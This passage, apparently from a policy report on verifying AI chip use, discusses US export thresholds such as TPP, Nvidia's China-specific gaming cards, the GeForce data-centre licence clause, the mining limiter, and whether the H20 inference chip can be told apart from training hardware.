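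The computer was still many steps from a bomb, because a simulation doesn't produce plutonium. Arquilla expected freer computer exports to create few new nuclear states but to help existing ones improve their weapons. A 2001 Energy Department study, cited by the GAO, likewise found that 10,000 MTOPS of computing power would be significantly useful to China's weapons designers.

Running a different program was enough to switch the computer from weather to weapons work, and the machine would look the same. Officials from the Energy Department and its weapons laboratories told the GAO that even a remote monitoring device could not detect which applications a computer was running. A country that tests weapon designs on a computer may also need fewer live tests, which could leave less physical evidence elsewhere.

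Supervision made it harder to switch a computer to an unauthorised use. The user needed an approved account, someone might inspect the program, and logs were kept for two years. A speed limit only determined which computers were supervised.

Supervision held up better for that reason, and because a ban on nuclear weapons calculations does not go out of date when chips get faster. The government revised its speed limits seven times between 1993 and 2002, then abandoned the unit they were measured in. It kept the safeguard plans in 2006, and a copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still requires them.

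But supervision was easier, since it covered a small number of expensive machines whose owners had agreed to it. It also depended on inspectors having access to the machines. In January 2002, a Commerce Department official testified that more than 700 checks on American computers in China were still outstanding, because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

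## Nvidia's gaming cards: a speed threshold, a licence clause and a mining limiter

Speed limits on supercomputers stopped making sense partly because office computers reached the same speeds. Today's chip rules have a similar problem with graphics cards made for video games. A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a GPU and its memory. Nvidia sells GeForce cards for games and much more expensive cards for data centres, and some models in the two ranges share the same chip design. The US government has tried to separate the two ranges with a performance score. Nvidia has tried to reserve gaming cards for gamers through a licence clause and, for a time, a limiter that detected cryptocurrency mining.

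### A score for chips

When the United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, its test included the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed chips for China with slower links, and a year later the government dropped link speed from the test, as CSET recounts. Gaming cards, which have no fast links, had escaped the first rule for that reason. They lost this protection under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which relies on a score called Total Processing Performance:

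TPP = 2 × M × b

*M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. *b* is the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. Chips often work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by *b* makes the score depend less on which length the manufacturer advertises. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau accepts the highest speed in the manufacturer's literature, so nobody has to test the chip.

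The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could order several small chips that together matched a restricted one.

For exports to China, the 2023 rule worked roughly like this:

| Chip's score | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for them |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, normally refused | Advance notice |
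| TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused | No restriction under this rule |
| Certain lower combinations of TPP and density | Advance notice | No restriction under this rule |

An exporter who gave advance notice had to wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to object, and could not use this procedure to sell to military buyers.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip covers 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2023, does about 330 trillion such operations per second on a chip of roughly 609 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of about 5,285 and a density of 8.7. The gaming card's TPP was a third of the H100's but a tenth over the limit.

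Even Nvidia seemed unsure whether the rule covered the RTX 4090. Its first statement to investors listed the card among the affected products, beside the H100 and other data-centre chips, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*. A second statement, about a week later, left the card out. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* treated the omission as good news for gamers, reasoning that the rule covered only data-centre products. The Commerce Department then explained that some other products also needed a licence, apparently including the RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The text of the rule made the notice procedure available for such cards, but Nvidia had no assurance that officials would allow the exports.

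Nvidia instead made a slightly smaller version for China, the RTX 4090D. A GPU consists largely of identical blocks of arithmetic units. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* lists 128 active blocks in the RTX 4090 and 114 in the RTX 4090D, with the same top clock speed. The score falls in proportion:

5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 ≈ 4,707

With 117 blocks, the RTX 4090D would have exceeded the limit of 4,800. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* confirms that Nvidia could sell the smaller card in China because it scored below that limit.

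Tests cited by Tom's Hardware found the RTX 4090D about 10% slower than the RTX 4090 at AI work and 5% slower in games. Owners could raise its clock speed until it matched the RTX 4090, but its official score stayed the same because that score comes from Nvidia's published figures. Speed thresholds had the same weakness in the 1990s, when upgrades after the sale made the IBM supercomputer in India four times as fast.

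The RTX 4090D's exemption also depended on Nvidia selling it as a consumer card. Its density is about 7.7, well above the threshold of 5.92, so Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the same card as a data-centre product. A Chinese buyer could still put it in a data centre. The bureau had exempted consumer chips so that the thresholds would not cover more and more of them as they improved, and it asked the public how to define the exempt chips more precisely.

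Whether a product is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is a reasonable guide to its typical buyer, since most people who buy a gaming card presumably play games. But it is close to useless for judging how a particular rack of cards is used, because buyers can ignore the seller's marketing.

### The flagship card in 2026

The RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090 in January 2025. Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,352 trillion 4-bit AI operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut that doubles the speed. The TPP formula excludes the shortcut and multiplies the speed by the number of bits, so the card scores 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4, or about 6,700, which is 40% over the limit.

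Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D for China and advertised it at 2,375 trillion operations. By the same calculation, that card scores 4,750. Nvidia kept all the main graphics cores, so AI arithmetic slowed by 29% while games ran at nearly the same speed. A manufacturer can therefore make a card somewhat slower at AI with little effect on games. But the reduced card still does more AI arithmetic than an RTX 4090D, and anyone who accepts slower results can use it for the same work. A later version, the D V2, also has less memory.

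The basic rule has stayed in place. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) still explained how exporters should treat the most restricted category of chips. In January, the bureau had agreed to consider individual applications for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 is far below both figures, so in principle an exporter could now apply with some hope of success. In October, however, TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) still listed the standard card as barred from mainland China.

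The cards still reach China. After RTX 5090s made by the Taiwanese company MSI turned up there, MSI said that they came from shops abroad and that unauthorised distributors had imported them, according to TweakTown's *MSI denies involvement after a shipment of its GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs*.

Micro Center, an American shop chain, has begun requiring buyers of an RTX 5090 to show identification, say where they will install it and promise that it will stay in the United States (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*). A customer buying for someone else must also name that person and state the intended use, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书*). The chain's form follows federal advice on preventing smuggling, but the government does not seem to require it (TweakTown, 2026, *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID*).

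As with the aluminium tubes, the shop has to rely on the buyer's answers and can't easily check them. The Chinese report says the form doesn't record the card's serial number, so an investigator who found a smuggled card couldn't use the form to trace its buyer. TechSpot asks what happens if an honest buyer sells the computer years later and the next owner takes it abroad.

More gaming cards may eventually need such forms. The next card down, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600. The flagship's score rose by about 27% from one generation to the next, and two more increases of that size would take the cheaper card to about 5,800. Officials would then have to raise the limit, as they repeatedly did with supercomputers, or restrict a card that far more people buy.

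### A line drawn by contract

Nvidia had its own reasons to keep gaming cards out of data centres. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two GeForce cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in AI. Many others then used gaming cards too, because they did similar work to data-centre cards for a fraction of the price.

Nvidia had already made its GeForce cards slow at arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, so a laboratory that wanted fast, precise simulations had to buy the more expensive cards. This limit mattered much less once AI, which relies on shorter numbers, became a major use of GPUs. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* reports that customers had begun filling data centres with the cheaper cards.

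At the end of 2017, Nvidia added a clause to the licence for its GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to operate the company's gaming cards. The clause said the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, which in practice mostly meant mining cryptocurrency. The Register (2018) pointed out that this ruled out using racks of gaming cards for machine learning, simulation or data analysis. Because the condition applied to the driver, a company that owned its cards could still break the licence by using them in a data centre.

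The clause had an effect almost at once. Sakura Internet, a large Japanese data-centre company, suspended new orders for one of its GPU servers in December 2017. According to TechPowerUp, which published a translation of the company's notice, Nvidia had told Sakura to stop offering servers with Titan X cards, high-end relatives of the GeForce range.

Nvidia said it had not built these cards for data centres, but many people saw the clause as a way to protect sales of the similar, more expensive Tesla range, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. The exemption for mining supports their view. Mining farms run rows of cards day and night, often in worse conditions than a data centre, so Nvidia had little reason to exempt them if it was worried about wear or overheating. But miners had no use for a Tesla card's features and were unlikely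 to buy one, so Nvidia lost few sales by letting them use GeForce cards.

The licence did not define "data centre". *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a discussion on the forum of Lambda Labs, which sells computers for AI, suggested that a small rack in an office would probably not count and a warehouse full of servers would. It also said that the clause should not apply to drivers released before the change.

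A clause like this can restrain a company with a public price list and a relationship with Nvidia to protect, as Sakura's response shows, but it gave Nvidia no way to find a company that kept quiet. An owner could comply with the licence while mining on a row of cards and break it an hour later by training a neural network on them. Unlike a speed score, the clause referred to what the owner was doing, but to enforce it Nvidia needed to know the workload, and it did not.

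### The mining limiter

In 2021, Nvidia wanted to discourage the miners it had exempted. The price of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people mined mainly with GPUs, had risen so far that miners were buying gaming cards faster than shops could stock them. Nvidia responded with a limiter that it later called Lite Hash Rate. Miners earn new coins by winning a guessing game, and the hash rate is how fast they can guess. The card's software cut the hash rate by about half when it detected signs of Ethereum mining, but it didn't slow down games.

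The RTX 3060 had the limiter when it went on sale on 25 February 2021. Nvidia added it to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards that May, and the RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti had it from their launch in June. Cards already sold did not get the limiter, and neither did the top model, the RTX 3090. Nvidia also offered miners a separate range of cards with no display outputs.

Halving the speed could more than double the time a card took to pay for itself. If a card costs *C*, earns *r* a day and uses electricity worth *e* a day, the time in days is

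normal card: C/(r − e)  limited card: C/(r/2 − e)

Suppose a $500 card earns $6 a day and uses $1 of electricity. It pays for itself in 100 days. If its earnings are halved and its electricity cost stays the same, it takes 250 days. A miner who expected the boom to end within the year might well decide not to buy it.

*Nvidia rushing RTX 4090 shipments to China before US export ban*, an article from 2023, describes the hope that the mining limiter would leave more cards for gamers. It also suggests that any attempt to slow the RTX 4090 by changing its built-in software might not last, because miners had found ways around the limiter. They recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and practically all of it by May 2022. Earlier in 2022, hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter.

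Conditions were unusually favourable for detecting Ethereum mining. Every miner had to perform the same calculation, or the network would reject the result, so Nvidia knew exactly what to look for. AI developers, by contrast, can change a model's design, the order of the calculations and the length of the numbers. The power measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that a detector could still recognise training in general. But the limiter failed against owners who, for about fifteen months, had the cards in their possession and money to gain by defeating it.

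A treaty could enforce such a limit better than Nvidia did. Nvidia had no right to visit mining farms or examine their cards, and a miner who defeated the limit faced no penalty beyond perhaps a lost warranty. Inspectors who could repeatedly check the same cards' software would make tampering riskier. Even so, slowing a forbidden program is weak control if the owner isn't trying to make a profit. A government that wants a particular model may be willing to wait twice as long for it, just as a weapons designer could wait for the slower Cray.

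### From mining to AI

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped using the guessing game to confirm transactions, which immediately ended GPU mining of the currency. Some owners used their cards to mine less valuable currencies or sold them to gamers. Others rented them out for rendering films and for AI.

The best-known company to move from mining to AI is CoreWeave. Former energy and commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, an Ethereum mining business. After cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, it began renting GPUs to other companies while continuing to mine for a few years. When Ethereum mining ended, CoreWeave expanded just as demand for AI took off. By the end of 2024 it operated more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs.

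Most of those were new data-centre chips, not gaming cards left over from mining, so CoreWeave is a better example of a business changing its purpose than of individual cards doing so. It carried over its experience of buying GPUs in bulk, finding cheap electricity and running large numbers of machines. Old mining machines are often poor at AI training because mining needs very little data to pass between cards, so their builders saved money on the connections. They are better suited to jobs that fit on a single card, such as rendering one frame of a film or generating one picture.

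An inspector who classed CoreWeave's buildings as mining farms in 2018 would have been right, but the label would have been badly out of date a few years later.

### Slow links and small memories

Defenders of a hardware rule can reply that gaming cards are not suited to dangerous AI work, because they exchange data slowly and have much less memory than data-centre chips. Three RTX 4090s have about the same combined TPP as one H100, but they are a poor substitute for it in a large training run.

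For example, to train a model with 70 billion parameters, the chips must store each parameter, its gradient and some running figures for the next update. This usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, so just storing this data takes 47 of the gaming cards or 14 H100s.

The cards also have to combine their results at every step. The slopes alone take up 140 gigabytes, at two bytes each. An RTX 4090 can send about 32 gigabytes per second to the rest of its computer, and an H100 can send about 450 to neighbouring chips. Sending the slopes once would take the gaming card more than four seconds and the H100 about a third of a second. A training run has many thousands of steps, and the gaming cards would spend much of their time waiting for data.

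The reply is therefore sound for the largest models. The US government was interested in using this difference more. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for designs that would let a group of, say, 256 AI chips communicate freely with one another but exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. At that speed, sending the 140 gigabytes of slopes would take over two minutes. Exporters could sell such a group more freely, because buyers could use it for small and medium training runs but would struggle to join several groups for a very large one. Link speed is a sensible marker for that purpose, even though the government had dropped it from the main test because Nvidia could build chips just below the limit.

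The reply is much weaker for running a model that someone else has trained. An RTX 4090 can hold at most 12 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 48 billion if they are reduced to 4 bits each, and somewhat fewer in practice because the card needs working space. A larger model can be split among several cards, and slow links are less of a problem because the cards pass only small intermediate results to one another. Gaming cards are also adequate for adapting a modest model to a new task, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch.

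Buyers seem to find the shortcomings tolerable. HotHardware's *US Walks Back Stern Warning To NVIDIA Over China-Bound AI Chips* describes companies stripping down RTX 4090s for AI work when they could not get data-centre chips. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found Chinese repair shops salvaging parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and modifying them by hand. Chinese sellers also offer RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount.

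Slow links and small memories make gaming cards an expensive and awkward way to train a frontier model, but the cards are not harmless. Developers are also finding ways to train with less communication between chips, which is a problem for any treaty that counts chips by the cluster.

### What an inspector could learn from a gaming card

Innocent use is more common here than in any of the earlier cases, since most Nvidia GPUs are in ordinary computers. A single RTX 5090 is almost no evidence of its owner's intentions. Ten thousand in a warehouse would justify an inspection, but the owner might be rendering films, mining one of the cryptocurrencies that still use GPUs, or renting out computers for games.

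The steps to harm depend on what the owner wants to do. To train a leading model, they would need thousands of cards, a way around the slow links between them, and the usual data, engineers and electricity. Running a leaked dangerous model might take only a few cards and a download.

The owner of a gaming card can switch it to a different program in minutes, as with any other GPU. CoreWeave took several years to turn its mining business into an AI business, but it spent most of that time finding customers, money and new chips. An inspector is more likely to notice a business changing on that scale than a chip running a different program.

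A gaming card normally looks the same whatever it is running, but modified cards are an exception. Current games don't need 48 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, so an inspector who found a rack of rebuilt cards would have fairly good evidence that someone meant them for AI or other heavy computing, much as a thinned aluminium tube would have pointed to a centrifuge. The inspector could not tell from the extra memory which model the owner was running, or whether an agreement allowed it. The mining limiter showed that software on a card can recognise one kind of work while it is running, at least until the owner interferes.

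## The H20: a chip sold for running models, not for training them

Nvidia removed about a tenth of the arithmetic units from its gaming card for China. It made a larger cut to the H20, its chip for Chinese data centres. The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory about 20% faster. It is therefore slow at training AI models and quick at running them, and people came to call it an inference chip. If a chip could do only inference, an inspector could separate permitted from forbidden use by measuring a property of the chip, much as one can with uranium's enrichment level.

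Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives the H20's specifications. The H200, which the United States later agreed to license for China, is an H100 with more and faster memory.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
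| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |

The H20's TPP is about half the 2023 limit of 4,800. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists the chip's performance density as 2.9, about half the threshold of 5.92. Nvidia could keep memory and link speed high because neither score includes memory and the government had stopped counting link speed. American rules restricted sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, but only when it was sold separately.

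People began calling the H20 an "inference chip" only after it came out. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* described it as the training product and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, as the inference products. In the same month, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of the three chips, the H20, would run language models over 20% faster than the H100.

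### Why memory speed matters for inference

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory, and it uses each of them in only one multiplication and one addition. With a single user, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. The most tokens a chip can produce in a second is therefore

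memory speed ÷ size of the model

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Dividing each chip's memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, by 70 gives a ceiling of about 57 tokens a second on an H20 (4,000 ÷ 70) and about 48 on an H100 (3,350 ÷ 70). At those rates, the H20 uses less than 3% of its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic and the H100 uses about a third of 1%, so an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity removed could serve a single user just as fast.

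Real chips fall short of the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 serving one user reached only 27% of its rated memory speed in tests of smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Faster memory therefore helps less than the formula suggests, though a larger model would probably come closer to the rated speed because it takes longer to read.

Training makes different demands because the text already exists. The chip can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once, so it reads the parameter once and does thousands of calculations with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the general rule, which engineers call the roofline:

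speed = the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*

*P* is the chip's top arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory speed and *I* is the number of operations it does for each byte it reads. With one byte per parameter, *I* is 2 for a single user and rises by 2 for each additional user served at once. Arithmetic speed becomes the limit once *I* exceeds *P* ÷ *B*. With 8-bit numbers, that threshold is 74 for the H20 and about 590 for the H100.

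The H20 therefore reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. These figures leave out the record that the chip keeps of each conversation and has to read separately for each user. When conversations are long, the H20 stays ahead up to a higher number of users. It also has more memory for these records, with 26 gigabytes left after loading the model, compared with 10 on the H100. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of possible chip designs, finds that arithmetic seldom limits how fast a chip writes answers, but can do so when many users have short conversations.

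Before generating a response, a model must process the user's prompt, which it can do all at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) compares this phase, called prefill, to training. An H100 should process a long document much faster than an H20. The H20's advantage is in generating the response, a phase called decoding, and mostly with a moderate number of users.

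### Training on an inference chip

The length of a training run, in seconds, is roughly

total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved)

A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips would take about 29 days with H100s and about 195 days with H20s, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their top speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured 56% on H100s, while the research group Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for this kind of training. Using a different percentage for both chips would change the two times but not the ratio between them.

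A developer who didn't want to wait could use about 67,000 H20s and finish in the same 29 days. At roughly $12,000 each, they would cost about $800 million, twice as much as 10,000 H100s at $40,000 each. The H20 price comes from *The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimated that three Chinese companies had just ordered 1.3 million H20s, about 20 times as many as the run would need.

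In practice, the handicap may be somewhat larger. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the H20 with the H800, an earlier version of the H100 for China with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. At the paper's rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, training cost about three times as much on H20s as on H800s. Five H20s could not match one H800 in training. The paper attributed this to the difficulty of spreading the work over more chips, but five H20s have only three-quarters of an H800's arithmetic speed on paper, so some shortfall was to be expected.

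Researchers have trained models on H20s at a small scale. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) reports training tests of a 12.1-billion-parameter model on 16 H20s.

The evidence for a large training run is weaker. It concerns Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent trained using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Tencent's published code mentions H20s, but IFP concedes that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model and takes much less computation. IFP thinks Tencent probably did the main training on H20s too.

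If so, Tencent may have broken an American rule against using such chips in a Chinese "supercomputer", which the rule defines as a system capable of 200 thousand trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s can reach that speed. A cluster below the limit would have taken between four and nine months to train Hunyuan-Large. IFP considers a larger, forbidden cluster more likely. This is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that Tencent would not have waited that long, because nobody outside Tencent has published a count of its chips.

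### Inference as a part of training

The H20's weakness matters most in pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of existing text. Pre-training accounted for most of the progress in language models until about 2023. Since then, as Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference.

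In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It writes several answers to a problem, perhaps in mathematics or programming, and a program or another model scores them. The chips then adjust the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely, and the updated model writes a new set. Writing the answers is inference, and it usually takes longer than adjusting the parameters.

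The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements in which generating answers took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training round. In its own tests, the figures were 49% and 58%. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a training round of about 413 seconds, in which updating the model took only 10 seconds and generating and judging text took nearly all the rest.

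The share of a model's training that this represents varies widely. For two models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) records 1,697 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) in the main reinforcement stage and 327 in all other stages, including continued pre-training. Generating answers took 81% of the time in one model's reinforcement rounds and 87% in the other's, so about 70% of the total chip time was inference. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of a total of about 53,000, or 1.4%. Both projects started with models that someone else had pre-trained, and neither total includes that earlier work.

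The leading companies publish much less, so the size of their shift towards inference is uncertain, though the shift itself is well established. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pre-trained model, and attributes 18 months of improvement to later training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing company's site, reports a disclosure by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, that it used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the model underneath. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that public data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin.

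Developers also use finished models to write synthetic data, which is text for training the next model. Writing this text is ordinary inference, and the training may happen months later in another building.

Reinforcement learning can also be divided between groups of chips, and perhaps between buildings. Yan and colleagues used 24 H20s to generate answers and 24 H800s to train the model on them. Each type of chip was suited to its task, and the H20s produced answers at a little over a third of the H800s' cost. The mixed group finished each round at least 1.49 times as fast as similarly priced groups of only one type.

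The H20s in that arrangement never updated the model's parameters. An inspector who saw only those chips could accurately record that they were doing inference, even though they might be doing most of the training run's work. One clue would be that the H20s received new versions of the model much more often than an ordinary chatbot service needs, but she would have to monitor the network or the software to notice this.

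### From the H20 to the H200

American policy on the H20 changed several times, and the chip's specifications explain few of the changes. Nvidia made about a million H20s in 2024, when companies could sell them to China without a licence. In April 2025, IFP argued that inference had become critical to developing leading models and that the government should stop the sales. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* had made a similar argument in March.

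Shortly after IFP published its article, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for H20 exports. The official reason was the rule against Chinese supercomputers. The H20 was still within both performance limits, so the government was acting on what it expected buyers to build.

The restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025, after Jensen Huang visited the White House, the administration said it would allow sales again. By December it had approved only limited quantities, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), and Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to encourage companies to buy domestic chips.

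President Trump went much further in December 2025. He announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule allowing case-by-case applications on 13 January 2026.

The H200 is better than the H20 at both running and training models. It can run the 70-billion-parameter model at up to about 69 tokens a second, and 10,000 of them would complete the training run in the same 29 days as the H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term.

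In April 2025, IFP proposed adding memory speed to the controls. The January rule limits memory speed, but at a level well above the H200's 4,800 gigabytes per second. The government now relied on approving each buyer and attaching security conditions, and no longer tried to allow chips for inference while blocking chips for training.

Few H200 chips reached mainland China at first. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found negligible deliveries in July. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August under Chinese import licences, but had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland.

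On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was briefly away, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

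The day before Kress spoke, the US government issued new rules on foreign data centres. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the rules bar advanced American chips from data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers remotely. Like the supercomputer rule, they depend on who uses the chips and for what.

### Could an inference-only chip be a marker?

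The H20 is a poor test of whether hardware can separate inference from training, because Nvidia made it by cutting down a training chip. A company that designed an inference chip from scratch could separate the two more fully. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* noted in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or Google's equivalent, solely for running language models. Companies now have good commercial reasons to try.

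*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that a data-centre GPU's arithmetic units sit mostly idle during decoding, and that a buyer may need several GPUs just to get enough memory for one large model. It proposes chips with less arithmetic capacity and more memory for customers smaller than the giant cloud companies. *SPAD* (2025) proposes two kinds of chip, one for reading prompts and one for writing answers. Other companies have sped up decoding by putting much more memory on the processor itself. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) discusses several such chips, including one from the American company SambaNova.

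A true decoding chip would appeal to a verifier because software cannot add arithmetic units to it. Miners eventually defeated Nvidia's limiter because their cards still had the full hardware, but the owner of a decoding chip would have nothing to unlock. Buyers would also choose the chip because it was cheaper, so an agreement would not have to require it. This is the kind of built-in difference that Hickey recommended, and an inspector could check it by dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory speed.

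It might work well against large pre-training runs. If a decoding chip had the H100's memory speed but a hundredth of its arithmetic speed, a developer would need a million of them to finish the 10²⁵-operation run in 29 days. That many chips would be hard to wire together, and the developer would have trouble explaining why it needed them.

But few cloud companies would want that chip. By the roofline rule, it would reach its arithmetic limit at three simultaneous users. A company with millions of customers saves money by serving dozens or hundreds at once from each chip, and the arithmetic capacity this requires would also be useful for training. The *Economics* proposal avoids this conflict by aiming at smaller customers, so the largest data centres, which would matter most to a treaty, have the least reason to buy such chips.

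Another difficulty is that processing prompts, or prefill, takes plenty of arithmetic, so a chip that is good at it would look to an inspector much like a training chip. If services split their work between prefill chips and decoding chips, as *SPAD* suggests, a rule based on arithmetic speed would wrongly flag half of an honest company's equipment.

Decoding chips are ideal for generating the answers a model learns from in reinforcement learning, so an owner could use them for most of a forbidden training run and keep a small number of ordinary GPUs for the updates. An agreement would have to require a careful count of those GPUs and set a lower limit on them than one designed for pre-training.

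Running a model can also be dangerous. ChinaTalk endorses Dwarkesh Patel's remark that a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. The number of hackers depends on inference capacity, and decoding chips would make each one cheaper to run. A marker that identifies inference hardware could support a narrow rule against large pre-training runs, but it would be a mistake to treat the marked chips as safe.

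### An H20 in the warehouse

H20s have a very common innocent use, which is answering users' questions. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent serve huge numbers of people, and any of them could want hundreds of thousands of chips for this. Finding H20s in a Chinese data centre would therefore be very weak evidence of forbidden training. Finding 67,000 of them wired together would be better evidence, but a large chatbot service might need that many too.

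The number of steps to harm depends on which harm the agreement is meant to prevent. Pre-training a leading model takes data, engineers, and either tens of thousands of H20s or fewer chips and a long wait. Running a dangerous model that already exists takes far less, since a single H20 can hold a model with 70 billion parameters in memory.

Switching between inference and training is so quick that some programs do it all day. When the smaller *CantoneseLLM v2* model was trained by reinforcement learning, the job went from inference to training and back about every eight minutes. A typical round took 462 seconds, 373 of them spent generating answers by inference. Regulators who allowed inference but forbade training would have to decide how to classify a job that alternates between the two.

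An H20 looks the same from the outside whether it is training a model or running one. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe might detect training on an H20 that both generates answers and does the learning. But if the H20s only generate answers and other chips elsewhere do the learning, there is no optimizer update on the H20s for the probe to detect.

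## Scientific supercomputers: one machine for weather, weapons, codes and language models

A national laboratory's supercomputer has hundreds of uses, because scientists from many fields apply for time on it and bring their own programs, whereas a company that buys H20s usually has one main use for them. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, topped the public ranking of the world's fastest computers in 2022. It contains about 37,600 AMD MI250X accelerators, four in each of roughly 9,400 nodes (connected computers). It can do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 14,600 H100s.

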